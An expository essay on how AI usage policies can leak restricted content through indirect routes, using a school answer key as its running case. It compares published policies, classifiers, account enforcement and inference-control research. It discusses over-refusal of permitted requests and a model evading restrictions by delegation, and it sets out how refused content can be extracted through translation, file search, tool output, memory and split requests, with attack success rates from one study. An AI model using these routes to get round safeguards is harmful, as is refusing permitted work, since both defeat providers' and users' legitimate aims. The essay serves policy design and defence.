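# Keeping AI Usage Policies Consistent Across Indirect Routes to the Same Content

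## What a usage policy is and how the same content can arrive indirectly

A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what people may use its AI for and what the AI will not supply. The rules are simplest to apply to a direct request, a single message that openly asks for restricted content. The same content can also reach the user by an indirect route, such as when the assistant translates or summarises a document, searches files, relays another program's output, remembers an earlier conversation or answers a long series of small questions. A leak occurs when an assistant refuses a direct request for content but then supplies it by an indirect route, against the policy's purpose.

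### An answer key and six routes to it

Suppose a school gives its students an assistant that runs on a commercial AI model and can open the school's files. The students have a test next week with 20 four-option questions, and the school has told the assistant not to disclose the answer key. The assistant refuses when a student asks for the key, but the student could still get it in six other ways.

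- Translation: the student pastes in a copy of the key in a language he cannot read, and the assistant renders it in English.
- Summary: the assistant condenses the teacher's marking notes and includes the correct options among the main points.
- File search: a search for revision material turns up the key in a shared folder, and the assistant quotes it.
- Tool output: the assistant sends a practice sheet to a marking program, which returns the correct options along with the score, and the assistant passes on both.
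- Memory: the teacher drafted the test with the assistant last week, and the assistant recalls the stored key in a student's conversation.
- Partial requests: the student asks about one question at a time until he has all twenty answers.

When a student requests the answers to a test a few at a time, no single request clearly leaks the answer key. A student who guesses every answer can expect 5 marks out of 20. Each answer he obtains raises that by 0.75 marks, so ten answers bring him to 12.5, and it would be arbitrary to say that the eleventh leaked the test. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, avoids this problem by counting a leak as soon as the tutor states part of the final answer the student was supposed to work out, or an equivalent form of it.

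### The layers that carry out a policy

A usage policy is addressed to people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit academic dishonesty and the circumvention of safeguards. Users who break the rules may lose access and can appeal. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is to prevent real-world harm, and it forbids submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks such documents, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. A policy of this kind sets the standard that the other layers apply but does not itself inspect messages.

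A second document describes how the model ought to respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a case similar to the answer key, in which a developer instructs a maths tutor to give a ninth-grade student hints but no solutions, and the student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The reply that OpenAI marks as compliant offers to work through the problem together and asks the student for the first equation. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which *Claude's new constitution* describes as a mix of general values and a short list of hard constraints. These documents set targets, and OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It adds that the Spec covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory, monitoring and enforcement.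 If the school's search panel displayed the key beside the conversation, the answers would leak even though the model had written nothing wrong.

Refusal training is the first layer that acts on a conversation. The developer trains the model on many requests, each paired with the desired response, until it complies with some and declines others. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the company's approach before GPT-5, when the model either complied fully or refused based on the user's prompt. The model has little information beyond the current conversation, which may include the school's instructions, pasted text, search results and stored memories that the product has loaded. As OpenAI notes, an assistant rarely has information about the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. When a student asks why leaves are green, the model cannot identify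 this as question 7 unless the conversation includes the test.

Classifiers are models, separate from the assistant, that check the conversation. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the assistant's answer before or while the user sees it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic runs several at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a problem, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. An output classifier has an advantage on indirect routes because the key passes through it whether it came from a translation or a file search. However, a classifier that has never seen the test can't identify a row of twenty letters as the key. Anthropic also states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

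Account-level enforcement covers the widest range of activity. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations and can warn a user or close the account. It also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. Twenty small questions about one test could be found this way, provided somebody can attribute them to one student. The school's assistant reaches the model through the school's own account, so without user IDs the student's questions are mixed in with the rest of the school's traffic. According to Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a guide for developers, developers can choose whether to pass user IDs to Anthropic, which can pinpoint violations more precisely when it has them.

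*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tests how much the span of a check matters in practice, using a case much like the answer key. Two small open models tutored scripted learners on 60 arithmetic word problems, under instructions not to give away the answers. Three checks were applied to the same tutor replies. The first read each reply alone, the second kept track within a session, and the third kept a record for each learner across sessions. All three stopped the learners who asked outright for the answer.

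When learners asked for a full worked solution to a "practice" problem, which was the assigned problem with different numbers, the reply check and the session check made no difference. With either check or none, 58% of attempts succeeded with one tutor and 100% with the other. The per-learner record reduced these rates to 8% and 18%. Part of that reduction came from how the record compared solutions, matching their steps and ignoring the numbers, so tracking learners across sessions does not explain all of it. Against learners who asked for one step per session, the record did no better than the session check. Muttineni and colleagues suggest that four-step problems were too short for the record to help. In their simulation, which used longer problems and more sessions, it gave a moderate gain. A learner can avoid the record entirely by using a second account.

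### Why a refusal may not extend to other routes

Refusal training teaches by example, and many different rules fit the same examples. Suppose the training set contains a thousand messages that ask for answer keys, each paired with a refusal. A model could fit them by learning to withhold answer keys however they come up, or by learning to decline messages that ask for answers. Both rules produce the same behaviour on all thousand examples, so nothing in the training favours the first. They give different results when a student pastes in a foreign text and asks for a translation, because that message does not ask for an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not include. The company adds that no training process can cover every situation.

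Timing makes this harder. In a file search, the request is harmless when the student sends it, and the key enters the conversation only when the search returns, so a model that decides whether to comply based on the request alone decides too early. When the student makes partial requests, the model may never receive a single message that would warrant refusal by itself.

There is some evidence that models learn refusal quite narrowly, from examples of refusal itself. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing on a mixture of ordinary tasks, examples of handling risks and 81 examples of explicit refusal. With the full mixture, the agent avoided 66.3% of attacks on a safety benchmark. Without the refusal examples, but with the risk-handling examples still included, it avoided 13.0%. The experiment did not compare routes to the same content,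 so it bears on the answer key only indirectly. It does suggest that a developer cannot count on related safety training to teach a model when to refuse.

Hand-written checks can fail in the same way. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) revised rules for spotting leaked answers until they classified all 200 test cases correctly. On 200 new cases built around encoded answers, the rules caught none of the 100 leaks, while a language model that read the whole conversation alongside the reference solution caught 83.

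Narrow learning is not inevitable. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents to respect a limit on what they were authorised to do in tasks where breaking the limit paid off. The restraint carried over to new tasks, to other wordings of the limit, and from one overall allowance to separate allowances for each account. When the permission grew, the agents used the extra room. That is much closer to learning what a rule means. However, those tests varied how the permission was expressed and divided, while translation, search and memory change the task itself, so developers have to measure whether a given refusal holds there.

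### Dual-use content, over-refusal and differences that are intended

Some content is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. OpenAI's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone preparing a holiday display or someone building explosives. At the school, a clear explanation of the method behind question 12 is mildly dual-use, because tutors are meant to give such explanations and this one also helps with the test.

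OpenAI accepts that its assistant will treat dual-use content unevenly. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that might have a bad use. It treats the thief's conduct as human misuse, which it can address through its usage policy and action against the account.

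The opposite error is over-refusal, declining a request that the policy allows. OpenAI marks a refusal to the shop owner as a violation of the Spec, just as it would mark an answer to the thief. Over-refusal and leaks can have the same cause. A model that has learned to react to certain wording will decline harmless requests that contain it and let through requests for restricted content that don't. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines how over-refusal changes as requests become less similar to a phrase that triggers refusals, using a paraphrase with the same meaning, a version with one element dropped, and a version that differs a great deal. At the school, an assistant that declined every message containing the words "answer key" would be useless to the teachers and would still translate the student's pasted copy.

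Some differences between routes are therefore deliberate. If the teacher who wrote the key asks for a French version, she learns nothing new from the translation. Published policies often cover such cases with a transformation exception, which lets the assistant translate, summarise or reformat text the user has supplied. The student with the pasted copy sends almost the same message, but the translation gives him the test. The two cases differ in authorisation, which is central to the tutor Kadir builds. A worked answer that counts as a leak in one exchange is legitimate in another if an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's own policy permits it for that problem. The user's own claim to be entitled to it does not count. Similarly, Anthropic lets users apply for access with adjusted safeguards for security and life-science work.

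Consistency means serving the policy's purpose on every route, though the assistant's responses may differ. The assistant can keep the test secure while refusing the student who asks for the key, summarising the marking notes for him without the correct options, and translating the whole key for the teacher.

This requires the school to know its purpose, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as a leak. Kadir allows a tutor to work through a parallel example with different numbers because the target answer stays hidden. Muttineni and colleagues count the same example as a leak because the student can apply the method directly to the assigned problem. A school that wants students to learn the method before the test will side with Kadir. One that has set the problem as graded homework may well prefer the stricter rule. Until the school chooses, nobody can say whether an assistant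 that works through the parallel example has leaked anything.

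## What published policies say about translating, summarising, searching and splitting

A school can decide for itself what counts as leaking a test, but an AI provider has to make such decisions for everyone who uses its model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published much of their reasoning. These documents are strong evidence of the companies' intentions but weak evidence of how their assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

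### Usage policies are about uses

OpenAI's usage policies contain no clause on translating, summarising or splitting. They list prohibited uses, most of which are prohibited regardless of the route. For example, the ban on academic dishonesty applies equally to a student who cheats by having the answer key translated and one who asks for it outright. The changelog records that OpenAI "moved to an outcomes-based approach" in October 2022 but does not define the phrase. In February 2023, OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and content into a single set.

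Rules of this kind are hard to evade by rephrasing, but they give an assistant little help with a particular message. For example, a rule that forbids students from cheating doesn't specify whether a model should translate a given page.

Two clauses deal with indirect conduct more closely. One forbids aggregating people's private or sensitive information without their permission, so a user can break the rule by assembling a profile from answers that were each acceptable on their own. The other, the most thorough clause in the document, forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train rival models. It applies whether people do the work themselves, do it for someone else or have someone do it for them. It also applies to outputs obtained for another purpose and later reused. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing restrictions.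 For most other forbidden uses, OpenAI relies on a general ban on circumventing its safeguards.

### OpenAI's transformation exception

OpenAI's Model Spec covers translation and summary directly. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyse content the user had supplied. Read literally, this rule would require the assistant to translate any text a user pasted in.

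OpenAI narrowed the exception in February 2025, even though it presented that revision as reinforcing the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model causes no significant harm.

OpenAI's October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets out the narrower exception in detail. It divides disallowed content into three classes. "Prohibited" content, which covers only sexual content involving minors, is off limits even when the user supplies the text. "Sensitive" content, such as gore, is acceptable in some settings, including news and medicine. "Restricted" content, a term used more narrowly here than elsewhere in this account, covers sensitive personal data and information hazards, such as detailed instructions for causing harm. The only exception for this class is transforming the user's own text, so an educational or historical purpose makes no difference.

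The assistant may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format such text, or improve its grammar, on these conditions:

- The user must have put the text itself into the conversation. A link, a title or a reference is not enough, so the assistant may not fetch disallowed content and then treat it as the user's own.
- The output may draw only on the input. The assistant may not add disallowed material, work out missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions that are meant to cause harm.
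- The exception covers information and not actions. Calling a forbidden action a "translation" does not permit the assistant to perform it.
- Other policies still apply. The exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content.

OpenAI's reason is that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds very little risk. Many ordinary tools can translate, encode or spell-check a document without advanced AI. This is an argument about uplift, meaning what the assistant adds to what the user could already do. People also have many legitimate reasons to process unpleasant material, including content moderation and data labelling.

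The argument is stronger for some transformations than for others. A user who wants a document reformatted can already read it. A user who wants a page translated from a language he cannot read has the text but not the information in it, so the argument depends on other translation tools being available and good enough. That is a fair assumption for a page of French, but less certain for a technical document in a language with few speakers.

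Translating or tidying a text without clarifying it is also difficult. Suppose recipes were restricted content, and one had a smudged oven temperature. The assistant would be allowed to copy the recipe with the smudge, but not to work out the missing digit. Translators constantly make smaller choices of this kind, when the target language requires them to pick one reading of an ambiguous phrase. OpenAI permits improvements to grammar and forbids clarification of harmful instructions, but it does not explain how to separate the two when bad grammar makes the instructions unclear.

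The exception would not help the student with the pasted answer key, which is neither an information hazard nor personal data. The key is confidential because the school, acting as the developer, told the assistant not to disclose it, and the exception does not override such instructions. The assistant should therefore decline to translate it.

#### Supplied text and retrieved text

OpenAI's examples imply that the assistant may handle a private phone number that the user supplies but must not look up the same number on request. In one example, a user attaches an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. In another, a user asks for the personal phone number of the mayor of Toronto, and the compliant reply is to refuse and offer contact details for the mayor's office. OpenAI applies its privacy rule even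 to information available online.

This distinction makes sense if the harm lies in the searching. Someone who already has a directory gains some convenience from a spreadsheet, but someone who has only a name gains a number they didn't have. The distinction also relies on trusting users, since the assistant is to assume that they have the right to share what they upload because OpenAI's terms of use forbid them to violate other people's rights. It would therefore treat a stolen directory the same way as a legitimate one. OpenAI says it may block particular requests, monitor for unusual activity or respond to reports of unauthorised material. It keeps these measures outside the Spec because the model will often lack the context to judge.

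Under a separate rule, an assistant that provides disallowed content backwards, in cipher or in another language is treated as having provided it directly. This rule is compatible with the translation exception because the exception applies to text the user supplies, while the rule applies to content the assistant would supply itself.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published its latest revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new text organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, which include many indirect routes.

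OpenAI has not announced any change to the transformation exception. Its *Model Release Notes* cover the revisions from September 2025 to August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of such announcements, reproduces the October 2026 note. None of these notes mentions the exception. This is only modest evidence that the clause is unchanged, because the notes are brief and several refer to minor edits without listing them.

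According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the Model Spec now means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That gives the model a reason to consider what a reply would lead to, however the user phrased the request.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, an assistant that may not disclose an answer key should not have the marking program print it. The note concerns the model's own evasions, so it does not obviously apply when a user splits a request into small questions and the model answers each one in good faith.

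The revision also adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Most of this guidance treats memory as evidence of the user's preferences. Only the warning about private information applies to content leaking through memory, and it is not clear that a teacher's stored answer key would count as private.

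Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. This matters here because indirect routes produce cases in which considerations conflict. The text is the user's own and the request is ordinary, but the result is something the assistant would otherwise withhold.

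### Examples in which stated intent changes the answer

Both companies give examples in which the answer depends on the stated purpose of the request. This suggests that their policies limit more than what the user ends up knowing.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the assistant should give the formula and the result, perhaps with a word of caution. If another user says he wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough material, the assistant should refuse. The arithmetic is the same in both cases and appears in school textbooks, so refusing does not keep the knowledge from anyone. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose.

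OpenAI also rules out two halfway responses. The assistant may not decline to help with the bomb and then supply the volume of "just a sphere", because that would still deliver the content. It also may not ask the first user whether he intends to build anything, because OpenAI does not want the assistant to question people about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. A user who states no purpose therefore usually gets the benefit of the doubt.

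Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, has a similar pair of requests. If someone asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the person adds that he wants the knife to kill his sister, Claude should withhold the explanation, and it may respond to the threat. Claude may also remain wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the person says he was joking or changes the subject. This example is more useful for indirect routes than OpenAI's, which ends after one exchange, because the stated intent can still count when a later request looks harmless.

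A user who states a bad purpose therefore loses an answer he could otherwise have had. Stating a good purpose has much less effect. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive content, even for research that seems legitimate. In another of its examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up his insurance claim, and the assistant should decline the forgery but offer help with the claim. Even the shop owner who asks about shoplifting gets only a list of common methods, without detailed instructions.

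OpenAI goes further on political persuasion. Its Model Spec forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or group. In one example, a user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two leaning towards one candidate asks the assistant to change his mind. He appears to be asking for himself, and refusing outright would violate the Spec. But OpenAI wants the assistant to give general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

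In that case OpenAI considers what others could obtain by making the same claim about themselves, even if this user's claim is true. It could have reasoned the same way about the shop owner, since a thief can claim to own a shop. It does not explain why it accepts the risk with the shop owner but not with the voter. One plausible reason is that general arguments serve an honest voter almost as well as tailored ones, while a reply without the list would be useless to a shop owner.

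### Anthropic's constitution and the thousand users

Anthropic recommends as a general habit what OpenAI does in the persuasion example. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, and the two documents handle indirect routes very differently. The constitution has no counterpart to OpenAI's transformation exception, with its conditions and exclusions. It gives Claude a way of thinking about requests and leaves Claude to judge the particular routes.

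Claude usually cannot verify who is writing to it, and many people with different purposes send much the same message. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude treat its responses as policies, by imagining 1,000 users sending the message and asking which response would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Others are fine to fulfil even if most senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

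Suppose 1,000 people send Claude question 7 of a maths test and ask for the answer. Of these, 900 are revising from an old paper and 100 are about to sit the test. Claude cannot tell them apart, so it has to treat them all the same way. Giving only the answer helps the 900 a little and spoils the question for the 100. Explaining the method but leaving the final step to the student gives the 900 most of what they need and does less damage to the test. If the school has said that a test is due next week, a larger share of the senders will be about to sit it, which strengthens the case for withholding the answer.

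Anthropic notes that thinking in terms of policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking chunks. This is the most direct statement on splitting in either company's description of model behaviour. Thinking this way helps because Claude is supposed to imagine the people who might send a message in its context. Many sorts of people ask for the answer to one maths question, but a much narrower group has just asked for nineteen others from the same test, in order.

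That advantage depends on the earlier messages being visible. If the student asks each of his twenty questions in a separate, unconnected conversation, the imagined senders of each one are again the broad mixture of people who need help with a sum. The exercise then leads to helping every time, so he gets help with all twenty questions.

Under the constitution, Claude should also consider how much its help adds beyond what anyone could easily find. OpenAI uses the same idea to justify its transformation exception, but Anthropic applies it to requests of any kind, as one factor among several, and weighs it against the severity of the harm. At the school, this factor favours explaining a method that is in the textbook, but not disclosing a key that exists only in the teacher's folder. It gives less guidance when the pieces are public but the assembled whole is not, because each fact may be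 easy to find and assembling them may still save considerable time and skill.

A system that weighs factors can handle cases nobody foresaw, which is its main advantage for indirect routes. OpenAI's conditions are easier to check from outside, because an observer can usually see whether the assistant fetched a document or received it from the user. It is much harder to tell whether a model gave the right weight to how available a piece of information is, and two careful reviewers might well disagree.

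### The model and the product around it

The Model Spec covers only the model, so OpenAI may handle an indirect route elsewhere in the product. In its March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the intended behaviour without recording everything that produces it. The Spec also omits some distinctions in OpenAI's internal policies.

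If the Spec has no rule for a route, OpenAI may still have one in an internal policy or another part of the product, and readers outside the company cannot tell whether it does. The gap therefore shows little more than that OpenAI has made no public commitment about the model's behaviour on that route.

Other parts of the product govern the memory feature, but the model decides what to do with a memory once it is in the conversation. The October 2026 guidance on context addresses that decision. In the school's case, the simplest protection is for the product to keep the teacher's memories out of the student's conversation. The Spec can't make the product do this, although a well-behaved model might still decline to repeat a key that appeared there by mistake.

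Splitting poses a similar problem, even within one conversation. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the system shortens the history to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. A model cannot assess its answers together if it no longer has some of them, so a rule requiring it to do so would work only for short conversations.

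### The six routes compared

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how their models are meant to behave, and that little independent guidance exists for writing them. The lack of a common standard may help to explain why OpenAI has written a detailed clause on translation, while Anthropic has addressed splitting and left translation to judgement.

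In the table, "silent" means a document has no rule specific to the route, though its general rules still apply. The Model Spec entries follow the October 2025 text unless they give another date.

| Route | OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | OpenAI, Model Spec | Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Silent | Allowed for text the user supplied, with nothing added. A disallowed answer in another language counts as a direct answer. | Silent |
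| Summary | Silent | Allowed for text the user supplied, on the same conditions | Silent |
| File search | Silent | The exception does not cover content fetched from a link, title or reference. The privacy rule applies even to information available online. | Silent on passing on restricted content |
| Tool output | Silent, apart from the ban on training rival models with outputs | Instructions inside tool output carry no authority by default. The October 2026 text adds a note against indirect action by the model. | Silent on passing on restricted content |
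| Memory | Silent | Guidance on using memories since October 2026. The memory feature itself is outside the Spec. | Silent |
| Partial requests | Silent, apart from the ban on aggregating private information | Silent in the rules on disallowed content | Thinking in policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into chunks |

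## Should a policy limit wording or outcomes?

Published policies mix two kinds of rule. A wording-based rule depends on the user's phrasing or stated intent. OpenAI applies one in its spherical-bomb example, where a stated purpose changes the response from an answer to a refusal. An outcome-based rule depends on what the user ends up knowing or able to do. OpenAI comes close to one when it treats a disallowed answer written in cipher the same as one given directly. Where a policy doesn't cover a route, the assistant has to apply one kind of rule or the other, and the two often lead to different responses.

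### The arguments on each side

A school keeps its answer key secret so that the test measures what students know. A student who gets the key through a translation spoils the test as much as one who gets it by asking directly. A rule that stops only the second student restricts how students ask, which isn't what the school cares about. Supporters of outcome-based rules start from the idea that harm depends on what people gain, and that phrasing matters only as a way of getting it.

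Supporters of outcome-based policies can argue that people can ask for the same content in countless ways, so a list of forbidden phrasings will always have gaps. A policy that names the outcome needs to name it only once. It also avoids refusals of harmless requests that happen to contain particular words.

A policy that limits outcomes is hard to apply because the assistant cannot see the outcome. Two students may send the same message asking for the answer to question 7, even though one has already solved it and gains nothing, while the other gains a full mark. Anthropic's exercise of imagining a thousand senders replaces the unknown outcome with an average across them. This is sensible, but it will be wrong about many individuals, too strict with some and too lenient with others.

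The assistant can also infer something about intent from wording. Most people do not disguise what they want, and the assistant should not ignore a user who says he means to hurt someone. This evidence is weakest against people who know the rule, since they can leave their intent unstated. The assistant should therefore consider wording when it judges what will happen, but that is a poor reason for the policy to limit wording itself.

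Predictability is the best argument for wording-based rules. A user can tell in advance whether a message breaks such a rule, a developer can test for it, and two reviewers who read the same message will usually agree. Under an outcome-based rule, two users may send identical messages and get different replies because of a history that neither can inspect. But anyone who can predict a rule can also plan around it. That weakness is tolerable for minor harms, where fairness and ease of appeal matter more than occasionally letting prohibited content through, but not for severe ones.

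A provider can consider both wording and outcomes by stating the policy's purpose as an outcome and treating wording as evidence. It then has to say precisely which outcome it means.

### What an outcome-based rule has to settle

A provider must first choose a baseline against which to measure its assistant's help. The baseline could be no help at all, what a typical person could find in an hour of searching, or what this particular user already knows. OpenAI's transformation exception uses the text the user pasted, while Anthropic uses what anyone could easily find. Baselines can also shift when several companies offer similar assistants. Each company can then say that its own answer adds little to what the others would supply, and if they all reason this way, none of them withholds anything.

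The rule also needs to specify how much detail the assistant may give. For question 12, the assistant could give progressively more help by naming the relevant chapter, stating the method, working through a parallel example or giving the correct option. Kadir disagrees with Muttineni and colleagues about whether to allow the parallel example, and the rule "do not help students cheat" is not specific enough to settle the disagreement.

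The provider must still decide whether to assess each message separately or to combine messages across a conversation, an account or all users. Combining more messages catches more leaks, but it requires the provider to keep more records and know who is asking. It also puts more innocent people under suspicion, because a whole class's questions, taken together, will look like an attempt to get the answer key.

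### Counting the answer key

The answer key is a simple example of how the choice of unit matters. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so a key to 20 four-option questions holds 40 bits, enough to pick out one possibility from about 1.1 trillion.

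A reply that states the correct option gives the student 2 bits. A yes/no reply about a single option, such as whether the answer is B, gives about 0.81 bits on average (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42). The reply is "yes" one time in four, which settles the question and gives 2 bits, and otherwise "no", which leaves three options and gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. A student who tries the options in turn needs an average of 2.25 replies per question, or 45 for the whole test. Later replies give more than 0.81 bits on average because fewer options remain.

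Suppose the school sets a limit. What a determined student can obtain depends heavily on the unit.

| Limit | What gets out | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per message | The whole key, in 20 messages | None for other students |
| 10 bits per conversation | The whole key, in four conversations | Long revision sessions end early |
| 10 bits per account | Five answers, for an expected mark of 8.75 out of 20. Four students who pool their answers get the whole key. | The school has to identify each student |
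| 10 bits across all users | Five answers for the entire class | The first student to ask can use up everyone's allowance |

A tighter limit per message only slows the student down. He needs at least 40 messages at 1 bit each, or 80 at half a bit each. A limit on the total holds however small the pieces are, which is why some monitors are designed to track the total.

### Inference control in statistical databases

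Database researchers met this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average salary in a department, while keeping each person's record private. Denning and Schlorer's 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, illustrates what they call the inference problem with an engineering department that has one female professor. Anyone who learns the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can find hers by subtraction, although neither total is sensitive.

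An early defence was to refuse any question about a very small group, or about nearly everyone, which is much like a limit per message. Four years earlier, Denning, Denning and Schwartz had shown in *The Tracker* that this achieves little. Their invented database has 12 employees and answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so the database will not report her salary. It will report that the five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. They proved that almost all databases permit a general version of this method, which works on every record and requires no prior knowledge of anyone in the database. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still leave the records exposed.

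Denning and Schlorer sort the alternatives by how much history the system has to keep. Memoryless controls evaluate each question on its own, as an output classifier does when it checks a single reply. Audit-based controls compare a question with those the system has already answered. A priori controls fix in advance what anyone may learn.

Early audit-based controls had serious drawbacks. One refused any question about a group that overlapped too much with the group in an earlier question. This kept people from working out an individual's value by subtracting one total from another, but it also stopped most research, since researchers who report a total for all employees usually want the totals for men and women as well. A better design recorded every answered question and checked which individual values could be deduced from all the answers together. It caught exact disclosures but missed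 close estimates, and which questions it refused depended on the order in which people asked them.

Census agencies relied on a priori controls, suppressing each sensitive figure in a table along with enough harmless figures that nobody could recover it by subtraction. This protects the figure however many people pool what they know, but the agency has to analyse the entire table before publishing anything.

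Denning and Schlorer judge every control by its security, its cost and the harmless information it withholds. They find that more secure controls usually cost more and withhold more harmless information. They recommend combining simple restrictions with small errors added to the results, and suggest audit trails for spotting users who try to obtain restricted data. Denning proposed such a control in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, which calculates each answer from a random sample of the group. As the group grows, the relative error shrinks and exposing an individual takes more effort.

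The three-way comparison applies well to AI assistants, but adding errors does not, because a slightly inaccurate average salary is still useful while a slightly inaccurate answer to a maths question is wrong. The older systems' designers also knew every record and every way in which one total could reveal another, an advantage that no assistant's designers have.

### Classification by compilation

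The US government faces a similar question about documents. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. As with any classified information, an official must expect that disclosure could damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the preceding order contained the same wording, and the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to pay it more attention.

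The order's test covers a collection only if it reveals something that its individual items do not. A list of research projects may meet that test by revealing a direction that no single title shows. An answer key to a twenty-question test would not meet it if each answer were unrestricted, because the key reveals only those twenty answers. A policy on partial requests needs to cover both cases, because users can do harm by collecting many small restricted pieces as well as by combining harmless ones.

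*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on American classification practice first published as an article in 1992, argues against classifying a compilation unless the compiler has added something of substance. It relies on what some classifiers call the keystone principle, which holds that any body of classified information must include at least one part that is itself classified. Otherwise, adversaries could collect the unclassified parts and assemble the whole themselves.

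The chapter also describes a puzzle about thresholds, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified, the locations of all 500 are classified, and nobody has said how to treat a list of 23 or 498. Some official guidance restricted lists that were "substantially complete", which left junior officials to choose the percentage, a decision they had no authority to make. A model faces the same problem when it has to decide whether the eleventh answer is one too many.

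Applying the keystone principle, the school could have the assistant withhold the same five answers from everybody. Even if all the students pooled their answers, they could then obtain at most 30 bits, for an expected mark of 16.25, and the school would not have to track anyone. This would protect the test only weakly, because all the answers are equally valuable. It would work much better for content in which one step is hard to find and the rest is useless without it.

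Two features of AI assistants weaken the chapter's argument that unclassified items do no damage together because each does none alone. First, AI providers balance risks against benefits, and they permit many answers that each carry a small risk. A footnote in the chapter concedes that its argument may fail when officials do this, since the risks of several items can add up while their benefits partly overlap. Second, an assistant that selects and orders the relevant facts contributes expertise, and even the chapter would allow classification in that case. A provider therefore has grounds to be stricter when the assistant assembles the facts than when the user does.

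### The limits of judging meaning

Instead of counting, a provider could have a second model judge what each reply means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a check cannot be complete. It distinguishes syntactic rules, which look for fixed patterns in a text, from semantic rules, which depend on the text's meaning, and gives three reasons why semantic rules must sometimes fail.

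The first concerns programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, as long as some programs have that behaviour and others do not. Fully enforcing a rule against programs that do a certain kind of damage would require such a procedure. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. The theorem also allows for a checker that is right about most programs, or one that rejects any program it cannot verify.

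Their second argument uses reversible transformations, such as ciphers. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is equally forbidden when the reader can decode it. For any forbidden sentence and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second, so a checker that sees only the permitted sentence cannot rule out that the user will decode it into the forbidden one. Unless the checker accepts some leaks, it must therefore forbid everything.

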